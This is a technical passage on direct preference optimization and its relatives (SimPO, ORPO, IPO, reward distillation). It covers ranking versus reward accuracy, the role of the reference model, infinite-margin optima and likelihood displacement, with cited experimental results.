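Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguished reward accuracy from ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is how often the implicit reward scores the preferred response of a pair higher. Ranking accuracy is how often the policy alone gives that response the higher probability. In the example, where the label is "A over B", the trained policy is right by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

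Even perfect training need not make the ranking accuracy perfect. At the optimum of the DPO loss, the difference between two implicit rewards equals the log-odds of the judges' preference. Solving for the policy gives

π\*(y_w|x)/π\*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

where α is the share of judges who prefer y_w. In the example, the reference odds of A against B are 1 to 6, the judges' odds are 3.6 to 1, and β is 1, so the ideal policy still gives A only 0.6 times the probability of B. More than 86% of judges would have to prefer A before A overtook B. With β = 0.1, the judges' odds count to the tenth power, and a majority of 55% is enough.

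Chen and colleagues used this formula to compare real models with their ideal versions. They tested Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat on AlpacaFarm pairs that several people had judged. The ranking accuracies were 40–42%, below the 50% expected by chance. One reason is length, since every extra token lowers a response's probability and judges tend to prefer longer responses. Using the average log-probability per token instead of the total raised the accuracies to 53–54%. The ideal accuracy depends on β, so Chen and colleagues computed it over a range of values. Its median was 93–99% for total probabilities and 97–98% for length-normalized ones, except for Gemma, whose length-normalized median was 73%.

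Those ideal figures are less reliable than the measured ones. When all the judges of a pair agreed, the formula gave infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues replaced α = 1 with a number just below 1. But a small panel can be unanimous when only 90% of people would agree. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the judges' odds contribute a factor of about 3.5 billion, which is not enough to flip every ranking. If the preferred response is 30 tokens longer and those tokens have an average probability of 0.4, the extra length alone divides its probability by about 870 billion. The length-normalized ideal is also less reliable because the derivation supports the formula only for total probabilities.

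Comparing models before and after DPO avoids these difficulties. On the same AlpacaFarm pairs, the Tulu 2 model had a ranking accuracy of 41.9% before DPO and 42.1% after it, or 53.2% and 53.4% with length normalization. DPO hardly changed which response in a pair was more probable under this model.

### Why DPO rarely flips a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains this. Let c be log(π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The DPO loss on the pair can then take the form

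−log σ(β(log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)) + c))

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the logarithm inside is at least zero, which happens exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). For A and B, c is log 6, or 1.79, so the ranking flips only when the loss falls to 0.15. The trained policy's loss on this label has fallen by nearly two thirds, from 0.69 to 0.25, but the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly.

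For long responses the threshold can be far lower. If c = 50 and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall below 0.007 for the ranking to flip, so the implicit reward must predict the label with more than 99.3% confidence. The weight on the pair in each update shrinks as that confidence grows. When the ranking is about to flip, the weight is less than 1% of its maximum, and training on the pair has nearly stopped changing the probabilities of its two responses.

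Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues to see how often rankings flip in practice. They followed 1,000 training pairs through the Pythia run. The loss fell steadily and the gap between implicit rewards widened, but when validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had flipped. The pairs that the trained policy ranked correctly were mostly those the reference model had already ranked correctly.

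Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same split between the two measures and showed how much it depends on β. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested them on held-out pairs. The table gives the results for the Mistral-based model. The last column is its score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The score is corrected to remove the advantage of longer answers.

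| β | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

At β = 0.1, a common setting at the time, the log-ratio identifies the better response 72% of the time, while the policy alone does no better than chance. A smaller β closes most of the gap, as the theorem predicts. But the answers were best at β = 0.01 and got worse at smaller values, and the second model, based on Llama 2, degenerated at 0.005. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training, where ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own responses improved together at first, then moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference model.

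A low ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence that DPO has failed, because the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of quality. A model that could phrase an excellent explanation in a thousand ways has to divide its probability among them, whereas a stock refusal has only a few wordings, so each can be likely. The title of the paper by Chen and colleagues goes too far if it suggests that DPO learns no ranking, because the log-ratio ranks held-out pairs fairly well. Their result undermines the narrower idea that the trained policy's probabilities match the judges' ranking without the reference model.

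### Scoring responses with the policy alone

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the policy still works as a reward model without the reference. They used RewardBench, their collection of prompts that each come with a verified better response and a worse one, so guessing would get 50%. They scored fourteen DPO-trained models twice, once with the log-ratio and once with the policy's probability alone.

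Every model did worse without the reference. The average accuracy fell by between 4.5 and 18.0 points, from about 74% to 63% across the fourteen. Five of them show the range, with the last four columns giving the change in each part of the benchmark:

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
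| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Scores fell most on Safety, where many pairs compare a refusal with a harmful answer, and on Chat Hard, which contains trick questions and answers that look good but address the wrong prompt. Reasoning scores hardly changed, and most rose slightly, probably because many of the pairs contain the same code with and without a small bug. Any competent model gives buggy code a lower probability, even without preference training, so dividing by the reference removes useful information. Preference training does, however, tend to change how readily a model refuses, and that change is visible only by comparison with the reference.

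Lambert and colleagues also tried a "wrong" reference, a similar model with a different base. They give no figures but report that accuracy fell to about chance, which is worse than using no reference. Two unrelated models assign different probabilities to the same text for many reasons, including vocabulary and formatting, and in the ratio these differences can outweigh the effect of preference training.

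A mismatched reference model may explain the odd result for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which gained 36 points on Chat when the reference was removed. Two larger Qwen models gained 25 and 31. Lambert and colleagues note that the developers of the Qwen chat models documented training them with DPO but didn't name the reference model. If the testers used a different one, the scores "with reference" partly measure the mismatch.

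### Keeping both models

The simplest reply to all this is that the reference model is usually available. The developers have it, and for many open models anyone can download it. Needing two models is a minor obstacle, since an evaluator can run them one after the other without holding both in memory. Researchers still count the combination as a reward model. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well reward models handle typos and changes of style, lists DPO-trained models as one of three families of reward model.

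That reply is sound for a developer who wants to score text, but it means that the reward depends on the training record. Someone who has only the deployed weights cannot recover the reward, as the undocumented Qwen reference shows. Later training makes the record harder to use. If a developer applies reinforcement learning after DPO, the final policy's log-ratio to the DPO reference mixes the effects of both stages.

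A bolder reply is to accept that such a reward model consists of two language models and look for the pair that works best. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) first examined models trained by repeated rounds of DPO, each using the previous round's policy as its reference. The derivation suggests dividing each policy's probability for a response by its immediate predecessor's, but dividing by the probability from a much earlier model, either the base model or the one after supervised fine-tuning, gave clearly better scores on RewardBench.

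They then scored 221 pairs of models from the Llama and Mistral families. The larger the gap between the two models on a benchmark of answer quality, the more accurately their log-ratio ranked responses, and when the gap was near zero, accuracy was around 50%. Whether DPO had produced the stronger model made little difference. Nearly any preference-trained model gave a useful score when the denominator was a base or fine-tuned model from the same family. With added instructions for each type of question, one pair of 7-billion-parameter Mistral models reached 82.6 on RewardBench.

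The theory has a partial defence. In repeated DPO with a constant β, the log-ratio of the last policy to the original fine-tuned model is the sum of the log-ratios from every round. It therefore reflects the comparisons from all rounds, so it is no surprise that it works better than the log-ratio from the last round alone. This defence doesn't cover the base model as denominator, because the ratio then includes supervised fine-tuning, which uses no comparisons. It also doesn't cover strong models produced by other methods. In both cases the log-ratio scores responses well, but DPO's derivation doesn't explain why. Xu and colleagues have a good case that two language models can make a reward model, but it means that the reference in the DPO loss loses its special status.

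The choice of reference affects what the policy learns, as well as the scores computed afterwards. DPO doesn't require the reference to be the starting model, and Liu and colleagues tried two stronger ones, keeping each model's starting weights and training comparisons the same. Their Mistral-based model's best score on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.25 with itself as the reference, 20.25 with a stronger Mistral model and 15.37 with Llama 3 70B. For the model based on Llama 2, the best scores were 10.46 with itself, 7.85 with the stronger Mistral model and 11.17 with Llama 3. In both cases the score rose with the related reference and fell with the unrelated one, although a pattern from two models and two references is only suggestive.

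### Dropping the reference model

Other researchers removed the reference model from the loss. The most direct way is to use β log π_θ(y|x) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Liu and colleagues showed that this has the same kind of justification as DPO. The policy it fits is optimal for an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. When the reference is uniform, the KL penalty is equivalent to this bonus, apart from a constant.

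In practice, on the Mistral-based model, the objective reached a ranking accuracy of 69.7%, against 60.5% for DPO with its best β, but scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.25 for DPO. The policy it trained gave answers averaging 745 tokens, about twice the 359 for DPO.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dealt with the length problem by using the average log-probability per token:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

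Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The loss also subtracts a constant margin from the difference between the two rewards, so the chosen response's reward has to exceed the rejected response's by a certain amount. The motive for SimPO was that DPO's implicit reward and the model's average log-probability can rank responses differently. Meng and colleagues found that average log-probability gave the wrong order for almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly. SimPO makes these two orderings the same by definition.

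SimPO also produced better models than DPO in the paper's tests. Starting from a fine-tuned Mistral model, SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after the correction for length, and DPO won 15.1%. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the figures were 44.7% and 40.3%. SimPO's reward accuracy on held-out pairs was higher, and training took about 20% less time. Without the averaging, the Mistral model's win rate fell to 11.9%, and its answers became long and repetitive.

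ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, drops the reference model in another way. Let p be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token. One term of the loss raises p for the chosen response, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and a second raises the odds p/(1 − p) of the chosen response relative to those of the rejected one. The score used to compare the responses again depends only on the policy. ORPO scored lower than SimPO in the tests by Meng and colleagues, with 14.7% on the Mistral model and 28.5% on Llama 3. Liu and colleagues caution that such comparisons can depend on how DPO is tuned. ORPO originally beat a DPO model trained with β = 0.1, but DPO with β = 0.01 scored 16.25 against ORPO's 14.7 in a comparable setting.

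Both methods remove the need for a second model to compute the reward, but the theorem no longer applies. SimPO's reward does not come from a KL-penalized objective, and a SimPO policy is not in general the optimal policy for its own reward, so the algebraic argument for calling a DPO policy a reward model doesn't carry over. The remaining evidence for calling a SimPO policy a reward model is how well its reward fits the training comparisons and how accurately it predicts new ones.

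SimPO's score also doesn't quite match what the policy writes, because it uses the average log-probability per token, while sampling depends on the total. Suppose one response has ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, and another has a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.6. The long response has the higher average, at −0.51 against −0.69, but its total is −51 against −7, so the policy is vastly more likely to produce the short one word for word. Meng and colleagues defend the average as an approximation to what guides generation, and search procedures do commonly rank candidates by it. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized distribution.

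In methods that drop the reference model from the loss, the starting weights and a short training run still do some of what π_ref does in DPO. SimPO starts from a fine-tuned model and uses a small learning rate, and Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point was reasonably small. They acknowledge that without an explicit penalty, a policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

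A third option is to train a separate scorer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), rewards that depend on a reference model can be large for unimportant tokens and small for important ones. The survey describes Q-RM, which avoids this by returning to an explicit reward model, trained on preference data to score tokens.

### A reward from one model's logits

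*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that any model trained to predict the next token contains a reward before any preference training. If so, neither the reference model nor the comparisons would be needed to obtain a reward.

The method starts from the logits, the raw scores f(s, a) that a network gives each possible next token a after a text s and then converts into probabilities. It treats each logit as the long-run value of choosing that token. The value of the text itself is then V(s) = log Σ exp f(s, a), summed over the vocabulary, and the reward for a token is its logit minus the value of the text with that token added.

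Adding up these token rewards over a complete response shows what the method measures. The log-probability of a token is f(s, a) − V(s), so its reward equals that log-probability plus V(s) minus the value of the next text. In the sum, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the value of a finished text is zero, what remains is

log π(y|x) + V(x)

The second term depends only on the prompt, so this reward ranks complete responses to a prompt by the policy's log-probability. A uniform reference over responses gives the same score. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025), which trains small models on the preferences of larger ones, similarly derives a reward from the logits and then normalizes it for length. The result is the average log-probability, which is SimPO's reward without the factor β.

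The mathematics is sound, but the interpretation depends on its assumptions. As the survey explains, the proof that the logits are values assumes that the training text consists of nearly optimal expert demonstrations. The reward is then whatever makes that text look optimal. For a model trained on the web, a popular misconception can receive a higher reward than an unfamiliar truth. *LC-ERD* (2026), which uses the same construction to improve a model's reasoning, describes the recovered reward as characterizing the logical consistency of the data. This description is accurate only to the extent that the data make consistent text probable.

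A reward of this kind is useful if likely text tends to be good text, and the Reasoning scores on RewardBench suggest that this is often true of computer code. But it isn't the reward that DPO fits. In the example, it ranks B first both before and after training, although 78% of the judges prefer A.

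## What happens to the implicit reward when one answer always wins?

In the example of responses A, B and C, training settles because some judges prefer B, and the gradient from their labels eventually cancels the gradient from the labels that favour A. If every judge preferred A, there would be no opposing gradient. The weight on the pair would shrink with each update but never reach zero, so widening the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B would always lower the loss.

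### Why certainty needs an infinite reward

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, built a general criticism of DPO on this case. They start from an objective that uses the judges' preference rates directly, without assuming hidden rewards:

maximize over π: E[Ψ(P(y beats y′ | x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from μ, the distribution of responses that developers show to judges. Ψ (the Greek letter psi) can be any function that never falls as the win probability rises, and the whole family goes by the name ΨPO. Its best policy has the familiar form, with the average of Ψ in the place of the reward:

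π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(E[Ψ(P(y beats y′ | x))]/β)

DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(x, y) minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective.

The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to them, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, although the first change affects nine judgments in a thousand and the second more than four hundred. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and the formula gives the losing response a probability of zero. β makes no difference here, because an infinite reward divided by any β is still infinite. The KL penalty therefore has less effect as preferences approach certainty.

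The margin of a pair is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, before multiplying by β. With β = 0.1, a true preference of 80% requires a margin of (log 4)/0.1, or 13.9, which multiplies the reference odds by about a million. A preference of 99% requires a margin of about 46, and a preference of 100% requires an infinite one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rule for any predictor that minimizes this kind of loss, and its analysis of DPO's approximation error assumes that no preference is completely certain.

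### One label always looks like certainty

People are seldom unanimous, but datasets rarely show how they split. If a pair has one label, the observed preference is 100% whatever the true one is. When the true preference is 80%, that label has a one-in-five chance of favouring the worse response, and minimising the loss then requires an infinite reward gap in the wrong direction. Collecting three labels only partly solves the problem, because all three would still favour the better response 51% of the time, making the observed preference 100% again.

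Azar and colleagues tried this with three responses, a, b and c, and one label for each pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. They trained a policy of three adjustable numbers for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. DPO moved all the probability to a at every β they tested. The comparisons connect all three responses, but a never loses, so the data fail the 1957 condition for finite scores. Data also fail the condition when a response never wins, and DPO then pushes that response's probability to zero. Azar and colleagues expect this case to be much more common in practice, because a response that appears only once or twice may never win.

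A language model can apply what it learns from one pair to another, which a policy made of three numbers cannot do. Suppose a thousand pairs present nearly the same choice, and 80% of their labels favor the same kind of answer. A network that treats the pairs alike will predict that preference with a probability near 80%. Only a network that tells the pairs apart can increase each margin separately. Large models can probably tell them apart, since they have billions of parameters and far fewer labels to fit. More labels per pair would fix this problem, but networks of limited capacity would still fail in other ways, even with unlimited clean data.

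### The size of the reward depends on when training stops

When no finite margin minimizes the loss, the margin in a trained model is simply the one it had reached when training ended. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, turned this into a formula. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin Δ has size β · σ(−βΔ). Suppose that updates stop mattering once it falls below some tolerance δ, which stands for the combined effect of noise, a falling learning rate and the end of the run. Training then stops at

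Δ = (1/β) log(β/δ − 1)

The formula implies a predicted preference of 1 − δ/β, which does not depend on how strongly the judges preferred the winner. With β = 0.01 and a tolerance δ of 0.0006, roughly Kruzhilov's estimate for his own runs, the predicted preference is 94%. Halving the tolerance raises it to 97%, although the labels are the same.

The formula also predicts that a smaller β will not always let the policy move further, because β also multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference data at several values of β. The KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values the policy hardly moved. He used plain gradient descent. The adaptive optimizers that most developers use partly hide this effect.

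Logistic regression has a similar split between the order of the scores and the size of the gaps between them. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) explains that when a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, its weights grow without limit during training while their direction settles. The direction determines which of two items scores higher, and the length of training determines by how much. A language model's log-ratio is not a linear function of its weights, so this is only a guide to what DPO does.

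A large margin in implicit reward is still some evidence of a strong preference. A winning response's margin grows quickly if it shares its good features with many other winners, because their updates reinforce one another, while conflicting labels on similar pairs keep a margin small. But a longer training run or a higher learning rate could also produce the same margin, so an estimate based on it of the percentage of judges who would prefer the winner partly reflects the training schedule. This weakens the slogan on its functional reading, at least for uses that need more than the order of the responses.

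### Optimal policies that almost never write the winner

The implicit reward can also put responses in the wrong order. Suppose the only label is "A over B" and β = 1. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.70, B almost nothing and C its original 0.30 has a loss near zero. So does a policy that gives A 0.01, B one in a million and C 0.99. This second policy's loss is 0.00002, compared with 0.25 for the policy in the original example, even though it gives A only a tenth of the probability that the reference model did.

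Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the total probability of the losing responses goes to zero and every winner keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses that no judge has seen. A larger β can slow the approach to such a policy but doesn't change the limit.

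This result concerns what the loss permits, and a policy with one free parameter per response is hardly a language model. Fisch and colleagues therefore also study a policy that chooses each word independently of the others. Suppose the winner is "the cat sat" and the loser is "the dog sat". Both contain "the" and "sat", so the probabilities of those words cancel in the loss, and each update raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". Since the word probabilities must sum to 1, "the" and "sat" eventually become rare. The policy ends up writing "cat cat cat", and the probability of "the cat sat" approaches zero.

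### Likelihood displacement in trained models

Something similar happens in real language models. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when training lowers the loss but makes the preferred responses less probable. To test whether long responses or large datasets cause it, they trained each model on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. Both the preferred and dispreferred responses were one token long. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

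| Model | Preference | Before | Lowest | Opposed or distinct tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to variants of the preferred one, such as "yes" in lower case, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, the probability often went to a token with the opposite meaning.

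This happens because the last step of the network compares its internal state with a vector for each token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction largely cancels what the two vectors share, such as negation. Other tokens gain according to how well their vectors line up with what is left, and "Yes" may line up quite well.

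For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's internal states, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). To compute it, they sum the states over each response in a pair, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The higher a group's CHES score, the more probability its preferred responses lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as an indicator, did not predict the losses.

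Displacement can cause safety training to reduce refusals of unsafe requests, even when refusals are marked as the better answers. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also raised them, but by less.

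This can make the implicit reward rank answers wrongly, which is worse than getting their scale wrong. If a preferred refusal has lost probability and the harmful answers as a group have gained it, the refusal has a negative implicit reward and at least one harmful answer has a positive one. The log-ratio then orders the two refusals in the training pair correctly but scores that harmful answer above both.

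Displacement is often harmless, however. DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the probability usually goes to responses that are about as good. Some displacement is also expected, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. Those responses are then typical of what the model writes, so any movement away from the reference lowers their probability on average. Researchers are still studying the harmful cases. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) studies replacements for the KL penalty that would prevent displacement, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to pairs in which the preference signal is weak or ambiguous.

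### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

In RLHF, over-optimization means that the policy's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse, because the policy exploits errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same decline. They used DPO and two related methods, each at seven values of β, to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

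Quality first rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. The formula that earlier researchers had fitted to over-optimization in RLHF also fitted these win rates well. With weak penalties, the models were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. By then they had trained on each pair at most once, so repeated training on the same labels can't explain the decline. Updates from different pairs push the shared weights in common directions, some of which lower quality. Length was one of these directions, since the smallest model's implicit reward followed the length of its responses much more closely than the larger models' did.

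A better fit to the preferences didn't guarantee better summaries. For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward showed much relation to the win rate. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the log-probability of preferred responses, they again saw a rise followed by a decline, with win rates improving at moderate falls and worsening at larger ones.

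### Explicit reward models have the same optimum

The best reply to Azar and colleagues is that the infinite optimum comes from the Bradley–Terry loss, which explicit reward models use too. With a single label preferring A over B, minimizing this loss pushes the difference between an explicit model's scores toward infinity, just as it does DPO's margin. Azar and colleagues accept this, and they prove that whenever a finite best reward exists, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy even if the judges violate the Bradley–Terry model. Their objection is that in practice developers regularize explicit reward models, so the scores stay finite and underfit the labels, and reinforcement learning then applies the KL penalty to those moderate scores.

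A DPO policy underfitted to the same degree would have equally moderate rewards on the training pairs. If both methods stop at a reward gap of 2, both imply the same change in the odds. RLHF has the advantage that developers can decide separately how closely to fit the labels and how far to move the policy, whereas in DPO the same updates do both. The KL penalty in RLHF also applies to every response the policy generates during training, including responses like C that no judge has compared, but DPO computes its loss only on the responses in the dataset.

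The obvious remedy is to stop DPO early, but it is hard to tell when. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) warns that even held-out loss is a poor guide for linear classifiers, since accuracy can keep improving while that loss gets worse. Kruzhilov found DPO runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. Fisch and colleagues add that no single stopping point suits every pair, because pairs with very similar responses degenerate first, perhaps before the policy has learned much from the others. Developers can still decide when to stop by judging sampled answers, but this takes more work than reading a loss curve.

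### Giving the margin a finite target

Label smoothing makes the optimum itself finite. It treats each label as having a probability ε of being wrong:

L = (1 − ε) · L_DPO(y_w over y_l) + ε · L_DPO(y_l over y_w)

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits this version, conservative DPO, to Mitchell and notes that others have trained explicit reward models with the same loss. Under this loss, a pair with one label has its lowest loss when the predicted preference is 1 − ε, which is a margin of 22 when ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1.

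Azar and colleagues propose a different change, identity preference optimization (IPO). They set Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximizes its average win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. To turn this into a loss, they use each label twice. Read forwards, y_w won, and the target margin is 1/β. Read backwards, y_l did not win, and the target is 0. Squared error is lowest halfway between the two, which gives

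L = E[(Δ − 1/(2β))²]

With β = 0.1, the target margin is 5. If judges disagree about a pair, the best margin falls to (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share who prefer the winner. The table compares the best margins at β = 0.1 for two responses that judges have compared only with each other.

| Share preferring the winner | DPO | DPO with smoothing, ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
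| 99% | 46.0 | 21.1 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 22.0 | 5.0 |

IPO treats preference rates of 99% and 100% almost alike, and β again affects the result. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first, IPO gives that response a probability of 99% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, while DPO gives it 100% at all three values.

The algebraic reading of the slogan still holds after this change, but the reward is different. If the comparisons cover every response the reference model can write, β times an IPO policy's log-ratio equals the response's average win rate against μ, plus a function of the prompt. But the Bradley–Terry formula no longer recovers the judges' preferences from this reward. When every judge prefers the same response in a pair, the formula would put the probability of that preference at 62% instead of 100%.

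A finite target also has drawbacks. When each pair has one label, the target is the same for a close call as for an obvious one. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, grants that this curbs overfitting on obvious pairs but warns that it can be too cautious on more informative ones. Rho's alternative uses the score gap from an explicit reward model to strengthen the training signal from close calls and weaken it for obvious pairs. It beat the strongest competing method by about five percentage points, but it requires training the separate reward model that DPO was supposed to make unnecessary. Fisch and colleagues point out a more counterintuitive effect. Suppose the labels favour B over A and C over B. At β = 0.1, IPO sets C's log-ratio 10 above A's. Adding the label "C over A", which should strengthen the case for C, reduces the gap to 6.7, because the new pair has a target of only 5.

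### IPO constrains only ratios

In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) argue that IPO does not restore the KL penalty either. Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss depends on the probabilities of the two answers in a pair only through their ratio. IPO keeps that ratio close to the reference model's, but both probabilities can move far from their reference values if they change by a similar factor.

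This criticism is correct, and the IPO paper concedes the underlying point in an appendix. Its proof of a unique optimum assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference model can write. If they cover only two of three responses, infinitely many policies minimize the loss. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme case for DPO, in which the reference model is uniform and only one pair of responses is compared, with one label in each direction. The policy minimizes the loss if it gives those two responses half the probability each, but the loss can be just as low when nearly all the probability is on the third response.

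The summarization experiments are consistent with this. IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same β, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. But Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement with IPO, so infinite targets can't be the whole cause. A finite target stops the margin from growing forever but doesn't determine where the remaining probability goes. To address this, Jiang and colleagues suggest adding a term that keeps the policy's probability high on the data used to train the reference model.

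### Copying the reward from an explicit model

Fisch and colleagues bring the explicit reward model back. In reward distillation, they first train one on the preferences, then train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards matches the difference between the explicit scores:

L = E[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βΔ)²]

Here Δ is the margin of y₁ over y₂. The scores are finite, so the targets are finite and can differ from pair to pair. The pairs need no labels, so developers can include responses that no judge has seen. If the pairs covered every possible response, training would produce the same policy as perfect reinforcement learning on r.

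To test the method, Fisch and colleagues relabelled comparisons of Reddit summaries, using a reward model as the ground truth. This reward model tended to favour longer summaries. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. Distillation clearly beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, so that the data understated the reward model's preference for longer summaries. A version that drew on five reward models with different length biases did particularly well. On ordinary helpfulness data the advantage was small. The distilled policy won 65.6% of comparisons with the model before preference training, the five-model version won 65.8%, and DPO won 64.2%.

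Distillation supports the slogan in one sense, since it shows that a policy's log-ratio can represent a well-behaved reward. But that reward comes from a separate network, so the policy's quality as a reward model depends on how good that network's reward was and how faithfully training copied it.

### The choice of comparisons

With IPO, a response's reward is its win rate against μ, so it depends on which other responses the developers sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of μ changes the size of the gaps between rewards but not their order. For other preferences, the choice of μ can change the order, and no fixed μ guarantees the highest reward to a response that beats every other one head to head.

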